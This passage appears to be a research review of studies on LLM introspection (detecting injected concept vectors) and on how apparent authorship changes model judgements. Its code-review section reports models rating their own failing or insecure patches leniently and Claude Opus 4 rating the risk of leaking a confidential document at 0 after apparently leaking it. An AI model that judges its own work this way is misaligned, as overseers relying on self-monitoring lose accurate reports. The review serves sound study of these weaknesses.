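The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, which shows why false alarms matter. Qwen had no false alarms in 30 trials, so its true false alarm rate could be as high as about 10%, which is still far below its best detection rates. The figures for Qwen and Llama leave out incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause, so the rates over all trials would be lower.

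### How Gemma detects an injection

Lindsey's main control tested the simplest explanation for these results, which is that some concept vectors happen to push the model towards "yes". Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the model did not answer "yes" more often.

Macar and colleagues ran another test of whether detection depends on a single "yes" direction. They took pairs of concepts and injected the difference between the two vectors in each direction. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. Both triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma often detected, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it rarely detected.

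They then looked for the mechanism using transcoders, which break a feed-forward layer's computation into many simpler features. They found two groups of features that work in sequence.

1. Features in the layers just after the injection respond to the change. Macar and colleagues call them evidence carriers. There are hundreds of thousands, and each responds to particular kinds of change. Some are related to the concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to interjections and other informal turns of phrase.
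2. The evidence carriers suppress features in later layers, called gates, which promote the answer "No". A typical gate is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as an injection grows stronger, in either direction.
3. With the gates suppressed, Gemma no longer gives its default "No" and can report an injection.

To test this account, the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal level during the injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed state into runs without an injection, in up to 25.1% of trials Gemma reported injections that hadn't happened. The 200 features that most directly promoted "Yes" had no clear effect. The gates therefore pass the intervention test as a cause of the reports. The case for the evidence carriers is less direct. Removing all the carriers connected to the main gate roughly doubled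 its activity, but removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly, probably because many others have the same effect.

Post-training seems to build much of this mechanism. The main gate's response to injections is much weaker in Gemma's base version. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3.1-32B still gave many false alarms and couldn't tell injections from ordinary trials. After DPO, the next training stage, its false alarms fell to nearly zero while it continued to detect some injections.

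Macar and colleagues then ran their own training on 5,000 preference pairs, starting from the fine-tuned checkpoint. After DPO, the model reported injections 14.4 percentage points more often when one was present than when none was. When they trained it only to imitate the preferred answers, it reported injections 13.5 points less often when one was present. The contrast between better and worse answers seems to matter more than the answers themselves. Training data from any subject area they tried was enough to produce the effect, and no single area was necessary.

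### Do models know what was injected?

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something has happened without identifying what. Their main evidence is the models' wrong guesses about the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should at least be related to the right answer.

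How do they ever get it right, then? Steering a model towards a concept makes it more likely to mention that concept, so the right word may simply come out while the model is talking. Three experiments support this explanation:

- Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began its answer. Detection changed little, but Qwen mentioned the injected concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.
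- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer. Correct ones came later, after up to 43 words on average, as if steering needed time to overcome the default guess.
- Before the main question, the researchers replaced the model's "Ok." with the injected concept, such as "Bread." This improved identification more than detection, by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen compared with 11.4.

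Macar and colleagues largely agree. In Gemma, injections are easiest to detect and easiest to name in different layers. They also consider naming less interesting than detection, because a model pushed towards "bread" will naturally say "bread". Lindsey makes the same point about Claude. The dispute is therefore mainly about detection, and Lindsey's 20% success rate shouldn't be read as the rate at which Opus 4.1 can look up the content of its own states.

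Some evidence suggests that the content remains available. In a study discussed by Macar and colleagues and by Lederman and Mahowald, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a concept only during an earlier turn. The keys and values stored from that turn still helped the model pick the concept from a list. Lederman and Mahowald reply that steering can leave traces that make a word more likely without the model recognising the source of those traces.

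### Is the report about the model itself?

Unrelated questions such as "Do penguins live at the North Pole?" may be too easy a control, because they don't resemble the question about injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald kept the format of the original prompt but changed the question. When they injected concepts at one promising layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials. In 16.3% of trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always answered the cow question correctly.

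Injections therefore make Qwen more likely to accept strange claims in this format. But at the layers Lederman and Mahowald selected for closer study, it reported injected thoughts more often than it accepted any of these claims. The difference between the two rates is a better measure of detection than the raw reporting rate.

Lederman and Mahowald also asked the models whether a different model had received an injection. The models had no evidence about this, yet at many layers they said "yes" about as often as when asked about themselves. At some early layers, they said "yes" much less often about the other model. The first version of the paper presented this gap as evidence that models have direct access to their own states.

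They later lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt about the other model was much longer, and when they wrote equally long prompts about the model itself, reports of an injection were just as rare. A shorter prompt about another model raised the "yes" rate considerably, though it often remained below the rate for the model itself. That gap supports the original claim, but it depends on an unusual prompt format with an invented third role.

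### Injection or anything unusual

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a more basic objection. A model that answers "yes" may have detected something unusual without being able to tell whether it was in its internal state or its input. Injections are the only unusual events in Lindsey's test, so a model that could tell the difference would give the same results as one that couldn't.

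Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model, for example, that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. When the only answers allowed were an injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Gemma 3 27B detected some real injections with few false alarms, but they also reported injections in the gaslight condition.

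They then offered a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injection". Gemma mostly answered that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B, which had rarely reported anything when given two options, didn't distinguish the two kinds of manipulation either.

The results with two options can be read another way, because a prompt about an obsession does change a model's internal state, and the model had no way to report a textual cause. The failure with three options is more serious, but the models favored one answer so strongly that it is hard to tell how much they could distinguish. They were also sensitive to the wording and to the order of the options. Singh and colleagues claim only that the models don't make the distinction spontaneously.

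The "Bread." experiment partly addresses this objection. It put an obviously out-of-place word into the model's own turn, and neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B ever reported an injection when there was none. So at least these models don't treat every oddity in the text as an injection. But one stray word is a much milder oddity than an instruction to obsess over something, and the two studies used different models.

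One of Lindsey's experiments on Claude provides another partial reply. Lindsey injected a concept at the tokens of an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models did well above chance both at naming the injected word when asked what they were thinking of and at copying the sentence when asked to repeat it, so they hadn't confused the concept with the text. But copying a sentence is easier than judging whether an odd state came from the text or from somewhere else.

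Singh and colleagues think the circuit in Gemma is compatible with their objection, because it may detect anomalies of any kind. Researchers should be able to test this by giving the gaslight prompts to Gemma 3 27B, which both groups used, and measuring the gates. If the prompts suppress the gates as injections do, the circuit detects anomalies in general. If only injections suppress them, the model distinguishes injections from the prompts internally, even though it doesn't do so in its answers.

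### Labels that anyone could predict

Singh and colleagues also criticise another kind of test, in which a model has to predict labels derived from its own activations. In one version, Ji-An and colleagues recorded a model's activations for sentences about right and wrong actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried". They trained a probe on the sentences and labelled each one according to where its activations fell along the probe's direction. The model saw some labelled sentences and had to label new ones. Success looked like evidence that the model could monitor its activations.

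But if the direction separates right from wrong, a model can learn to sort the sentences by morality without using information about its activations. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the original labels before training the probe, so that its direction no longer had a clear meaning. The accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then fell close to that of always choosing the more common label.

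In another version, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, the labels measured how strongly a model favoured a fact it had learned over a false claim in the prompt. Gemma 3 27B predicted its own labels for the learned fact with 48% accuracy. A simple probe that received only the input vectors for the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", reached 57%. These findings fail the outside-reader test because the probe did better than the model with much less information.

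The objection doesn't apply to concept injection in the same way. The text is identical in trials with and without an injection, so nobody could distinguish them by reading the prompt. Singh and colleagues accept this. The result with shuffled labels is also less decisive than it looks, because an arbitrary direction is harder to learn from a few examples than a familiar distinction. It would help to know how well a probe with full access to the activations performs when trained on the same few examples.

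Singh and colleagues argue that the term "introspection" should require a separate process that monitors other processes in the model. Answers alone can't establish that such a process exists, so even a test that only the model could pass wouldn't satisfy them. A model uses its own activations to classify film reviews as positive or negative, for example, and nobody calls that introspection. Lindsey's definition also requires an internal representation of the model's own state, and Lindsey accepts that the experiments provide only indirect evidence of one.

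### How far to trust the reports

The experiments can check only a small part of what a model says about itself. When Opus 4.1 described an injected concept as "overly intense", Lindsey could confirm that the concept had been injected and that the model had named it correctly, but not that anything in the model matched the description. The prompt may have suggested such language. Llama's explanations of its verdicts about prefills have a similar problem. In one example, it cited an opening "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone, but patching could reverse its verdicts without changing a word of the answer, so style can't be the whole reason for them.

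Models' denials are also unreliable. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which Qwen and Llama denied detecting an injection, and used the activations at each layer to estimate the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". In the middle layers, this ratio was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but the later layers brought it back down. The ratio mostly didn't rise when the researchers injected concepts during ordinary questions.

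Training against certain kinds of answer may be part of the cause. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. At strength 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector, added to the activations at one layer, to make Gemma report injections correctly. On concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points, still with no false alarms. The vector is the same in every trial, so it can't contain information about which trials have an injection. Gemma must already have been computing something that distinguished them, even in many of the trials where it would otherwise have answered "No".

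## How apparent authorship changes the handling of new input

A model's answers can contradict information in its activations, so it makes sense to study authorship without asking the model about it. Researchers can give a model the same text twice, once as its own writing and once as someone else's, and see whether it defends, corrects or approves the text differently.

### What a fixed text rules out

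A model may rate its own work higher because the work is better. But if the model gives the same code 8 out of 10 when it appears in the assistant's turn and 6 when it appears in the user's turn, the quality of the code can't explain the difference.

Moving the text between turns changes more than its apparent authorship. A model is expected to reply to a wrong sum in a user's message, but it can continue from one in the assistant's turn or move on. Behavioural results also don't settle why a model treats the two versions differently. It might represent one of them as its own, or post-training might have taught it separate habits for the two turns. Only one of the three main studies below looks at activations.

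### Sticking with a visible answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) put 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of cities to Gemma 3 12B. After the model answered, a second prompt gave it advice presented as coming from another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, and the researchers made it agree with the first answer, contradict it or give no answer. The model could see its first answer in the assistant's turn in half of the conditions, and "xx" replaced that answer in the other half.

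The researchers could record Gemma's first answer and the calibrated confidence in it, then test the model again without giving it access to either. This design would not work on people, who remember what they have just decided.

Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Most changes followed contrary advice, after which Gemma changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85.0% of hidden ones. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, judging by the averages, because the software sampled answers at random and the second prompt was slightly different.

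Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answer came from Gemma's own probabilities and so added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call the effect a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to favour an option because they chose it.

This comparison doesn't yet isolate the effect of authorship, because only one version of the prompt contains an answer. Gemma might rely on any answer in the prompt.

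### Copying, context and another author

Three follow-up experiments tested other explanations. The first checked whether Gemma was just copying the answer it was shown. Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some trials the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these wrong answers and only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it doesn't copy blindly. But it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, and copying may matter more on harder questions, where Gemma has less reason to reject the answer it is shown.

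The second experiment tested whether words in the prompt outweigh knowledge stored in the network. The researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes, so that the prompt contained both the facts and the first answer. Gemma changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden, about the same bias as before.

The third comes closest to holding the text fixed. The prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. Seeing a one-letter answer therefore made Gemma less likely to change it when the answer was Gemma's own, but had no clear effect when the prompt attributed the same kind of answer to another model.

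However, besides changing the apparent author, the prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown, which is a reason to ignore its answer, and included no comparable statement about Gemma's own accuracy. A prompt that gave both authors the same accuracy would separate the effect of authorship from that of stated accuracy. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, 2025) also reports that the bias varies greatly with how the prompt is constructed and grows when agents perceive that they are in control.

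### Too much weight on criticism

Gemma was stubborn about visible answers, yet it gave in to contrary advice too easily. To measure this, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal observer that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. If c is the confidence in the first answer and a is the adviser's accuracy, the ideal confidence after contrary advice is

c(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a).

Suppose Gemma is 80% confident in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Gemma's ideal confidence is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, so it should keep its answer. But when the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. A fall of that size would leave Gemma about 37% confident, and it would switch answers. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

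An average of ratios can mislead, because the ideal change is tiny when the adviser is barely better than chance. The points at which Gemma switched are easier to interpret. An ideal observer would keep its first answer whenever its confidence exceeds the adviser's accuracy.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence above which an ideal observer keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept its hidden answer |
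|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the prompt said that 50% was random chance, so the advice was worthless, but Gemma usually followed it unless its confidence was above 77%.

The two biases have opposite effects on confidence, and in Gemma they partly cancel. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence in its answer was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. GPT-4o's confidence was still 0.25 too low when its answer was visible, and other results for that model also differ from Gemma's.

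| Model | Hidden answers changed after contrary advice | Visible answers changed after contrary advice | Size of the confidence change relative to the ideal (hidden answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – |

GPT-4o did have a choice-supportive bias when there was no advice, changing 0.7% of visible answers and 35.2% of hidden ones. Its own answer just gave it very little protection against criticism. (OpenAI doesn't provide the token probabilities needed to measure o1-preview's confidence.)

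Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, which is a common explanation for sycophancy. But they would expect a sycophantic model to give too much weight to agreement as well, and these models hardly did. Deference also can't explain why seeing an answer makes a model more likely to stick to it. They therefore propose two separate mechanisms: a strong reaction to contradiction, and a tendency to treat a visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it.

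### The self-correction blind spot

Models may also fail to correct errors in their own turn that they would correct elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) put the same error in either the user's message or the beginning of the assistant's answer. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the error was "The answer is 3." The model corrected the error when it was in the user's message, but ended its answer right after the error when it was in the assistant's turn.

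The benchmark has 286 trivial problems like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an error planted in the solution, and 448 problems with mistakes that other language models had really made. The measure is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn but 28% of those in its own has a blind spot of 65%, which is the relative drop in its recovery rate. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. For two closed models that allow prefills, it was 52.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4% (Claude Sonnet 4).

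Tsui prefilled the errors, so the 64.5% describes how models treat mistakes that only appear to be theirs. Tsui chose this design because a model that misses its own mistake may not know the right answer, but if it corrects the same mistake for a user, it clearly does.

Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the errors a model could have caught, but some of the corrections may have come from changing the prompt, as with the hidden answers that Gemma changed without any advice. The size of the blind spot is therefore uncertain for real errors, though it is large for planted ones.

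Adding "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. The models could therefore correct most of these errors without further training. But every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so a model that doubted everything after "Wait" would also do well.

### Missing examples of correction

Tsui's explanation is that post-training data rarely contains self-correction. He counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "Hmm" in training datasets. In five common datasets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained none, and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large datasets generated by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one dataset and 170 in the other. Much of this difference must come from length, since the counts are per example and reasoning texts are far longer.

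An experiment provides better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning texts that included corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%.

| Errors | Blind spot before | Blind spot after | Accuracy after, error in the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial problems | 83% | 9% | 62% |
| School mathematics | 97% | 35% | 36% |
| Real model mistakes | 89% | 21% | 23% |

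The blind spot shrank mainly because the model corrected more of the errors in its own turn, though the blind spot is a ratio and can also shrink when a model gets worse at correcting users. A blind spot of 97% on school mathematics means that the original model recovered from at most 3% of the errors in its own turn, compared with 36% after training. Over 98% of the training texts were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

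This shows that examples of correction can remove the blind spot, but not that their absence caused it. Results from Qwen3 models complicate the explanation that models simply lack such examples. These models can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same network. When its own turn contained an error, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 89% of the time in reasoning mode and 5% in ordinary mode. Adding "Wait" in ordinary mode raised the 5% to 79%. The network has learned to correct itself, but apparently does so only in the format in which it learned to.

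### Errors that grow through the network

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation. They describe an error as a small change in the model's activations and ask whether it grows or fades as the model continues. If J_t is the matrix that turns a small change at one step into the change at the next, the total effect over T steps is

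F = J₁J₂ … J_T.

The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of F. A change fades if it passes repeatedly through an F with ρ below 1, and can grow if ρ is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then spreads into the predictions that the model would need to detect it. They also claim that a word like "Wait" triggers correction only if

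κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ),

where κ measures the size of the change that the word makes to the activations.

This account treats an error in the model's own turn as a change in activations and an error from outside as a change in text, but in Tsui's benchmark both errors are text. The proof therefore depends on a difference that is missing from the experiment it is supposed to explain.

The rule for "Wait" also fails for Llama-3-8B. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate a ρ of 1.31 for this model, which gives a threshold of −0.13. A size can't be negative, so any added word should work, but Tsui found clear differences between words. Petrova and Vejsiu accept that the threshold is meaningless when ρ is 1 or more. They use a ρ of 0.95 to reproduce the effect of "Wait", but under their theory a model with that value has no blind spot to remove. In their proof of the rule, they also first derive that κ must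 be below the threshold and then conclude that it must be above it.

The two explanations also differ on training. Petrova and Vejsiu conclude that models need reinforcement learning to acquire self-correction. But Tsui's fine-tuning used only examples, as did the training of two DeepSeek-R1-Distill Llama models, whose blind spots were on average 84% smaller than those of the models they came from. Petrova and Vejsiu's theorem covers only examples without errors, so these findings contradict their broader conclusion but not the theorem itself. The training-data explanation is incomplete but is supported by a successful intervention, while the mathematical explanation doesn't yet explain the benchmark's results.

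### Steering a model to correct itself

Tsui also looked for the difference between the two conditions in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. He recorded activations at the last token of each error and subtracted the average for errors in the user's turn from the average for errors in the assistant's turn. He calls the result a conversational-role direction. Each error is worded the same way in both conditions, so wording can't confound this method as it did the role probes of Ye and colleagues.

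Subtracting the direction while a model processed an error in its own turn made the model correct the error more often. The effect grew with steering strength, up to three times the original difference. Random directions of the same size generally did little, and the opposite direction didn't help. A direction computed from the school mathematics problems also worked on the other two sets, although Qwen's blind spot on the trivial problems was too small to give a clear result.

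The direction passes the intervention test, but what it represents is uncertain. An error in the user's turn comes just before a new message, while one in the assistant's turn comes in the middle of a message or at its end. The direction might therefore represent that it is time to reply, rather than who made the error. With very strong steering, Llama sometimes wrote the header that opens an assistant's message before correcting the error, as if a user had just finished speaking. Tsui accepts that the design can't separate role from position in the conversation and makes no claim about authorship.

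"Wait" seems to work differently. It moved the activations along this direction by less than a tenth of the original difference, while clear steering effects required one to three times that difference. So a model can start to correct itself without representing the error as someone else's.

### Leniency in code review

Coding agents often review their own work before a person sees it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models rate code and other actions in three formats. In the baseline, the work appears in a user's message in a fresh conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appears in the assistant's turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single answer.

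The clearest numbers come from patches that GPT-5 wrote for real software problems. The researchers ran each project's tests to see which patches worked, then compared the results with GPT-5's ratings. The ratings separated working from failing patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. For a random pair of one working and one failing patch, GPT-5's ratings put the two in the wrong order about 1% of the time in the baseline and 11% in the same-turn format, counting a tie as half a mistake.

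The AUROC fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. Equal leniency towards every patch wouldn't have lowered it, because the patches would have stayed in the same order.

The effect also appeared in judgements of risk. The researchers planted code comments requesting insecure changes and kept the patches in which a model had complied. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared to be its own work. In a simulation of an office assistant with email access, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 after apparently leaking it. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The researchers excluded computer-use cases in which models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, which may make the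 bias look more consistent than it is.

Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce its leniency.

### Own text against other models' text

Khullar and colleagues also had models rate one another's patches. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even with the patches in the assistant's turn. This comparison changes the judge as well as the authorship, so it doesn't show by itself that GPT-5 is more lenient towards its own code. The full grid of writers and judges is better evidence because it lets us compare how the same judge rates its own patches and those of other models. Ratings of both correctness and risk rose from the baseline to the previous-turn format mostly when a model judged its own work.

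Results were mixed for text that the models hadn't written. In a test with fixed essays, three models judged the essays less harmful on average when the essays appeared to be their own, and seven judged them more harmful. Among those seven, Gemma 3 27B shifted the most, by 2.4 points out of 10. But in a set of computer-use scenarios that the models hadn't produced, some models rated risky actions as safer when the actions appeared in the assistant's turn.

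If a developer tests a self-monitoring model on a fixed set of examples, the examples will probably come from other sources. The test will then show little bias, and the model will perform worse when it reviews its own work. Moving the work into a fresh conversation avoids most of the problem.

Telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the user's message and attributed them to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. The average ratings were typically within half a point of one another. In the summary experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, swapping the authorship labels did change which text some models preferred, but those models were choosing between two texts of similar quality, where a weak cue can decide the result.

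### Recognition, position or commitment

Three explanations could account for these biases. A model might recognise its own text and give it more weight. It might treat any text in the assistant's turn differently because of its position, whoever wrote it. Or it might tend to stay consistent with positions it has already taken.

| Finding | Recognition | Position | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models don't correct planted errors in the assistant's turn | No | Yes | Only if anything in that turn counts as a commitment |
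| A visible one-letter answer makes Gemma more confident | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| This effect disappears when the prompt credits another model | No | No | Yes |
| Models are most lenient towards their own patches in the assistant's turn | Yes | No | If the model can tell that the patch is its own |
| GPT-5 judges its own patches accurately in the user's turn | No | Yes | Yes |
| "You wrote this" has little effect in the user's turn | Yes | Yes | Not easily |

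Recognition alone can't explain the leniency, because the patches in Khullar and colleagues' baseline were also the models' own work, in the same style, and the models judged them more severely. It also can't easily explain the results with one-letter answers, which have no style. Position alone doesn't explain why a model judges its own patch more leniently than another model's patch in the same place. Nor does it easily explain the result when Gemma was told that another model had given the first answer, since the answer seems to have stayed in the assistant's turn and only the description of its author changed.

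The commitment explanation fits the most findings, partly because it is the vaguest of the three. It requires a way for the model to identify its own commitments, which the other two explanations can provide. Perhaps a model treats a text as its own if it is in the assistant's turn, unless the text sounds unlike the model or the user says it came from elsewhere. This would explain why a statement about authorship can remove the bias in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment but can't create it in Khullar and colleagues'. It might also explain the harsher ratings of other writers' essays, if the models detected that the words weren't theirs, as Claude models seemed to do with out-of-place prefills. Nobody has tested this combination in a single experiment, and the evidence for its parts comes from different models and tasks.

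The self-correction blind spot may be partly a different phenomenon. When a new message prompted Gemma 3 12B to reconsider, it changed most of the wrong answers that researchers had put in its turn. The models in Tsui's benchmark had no such prompt and had to interrupt their own answer to correct it. They often left even "1 + 1 = 3" uncorrected, perhaps less because they avoid criticising their own output than because nothing prompted them to check it. That would also explain why adding a single "Wait" helps so much.
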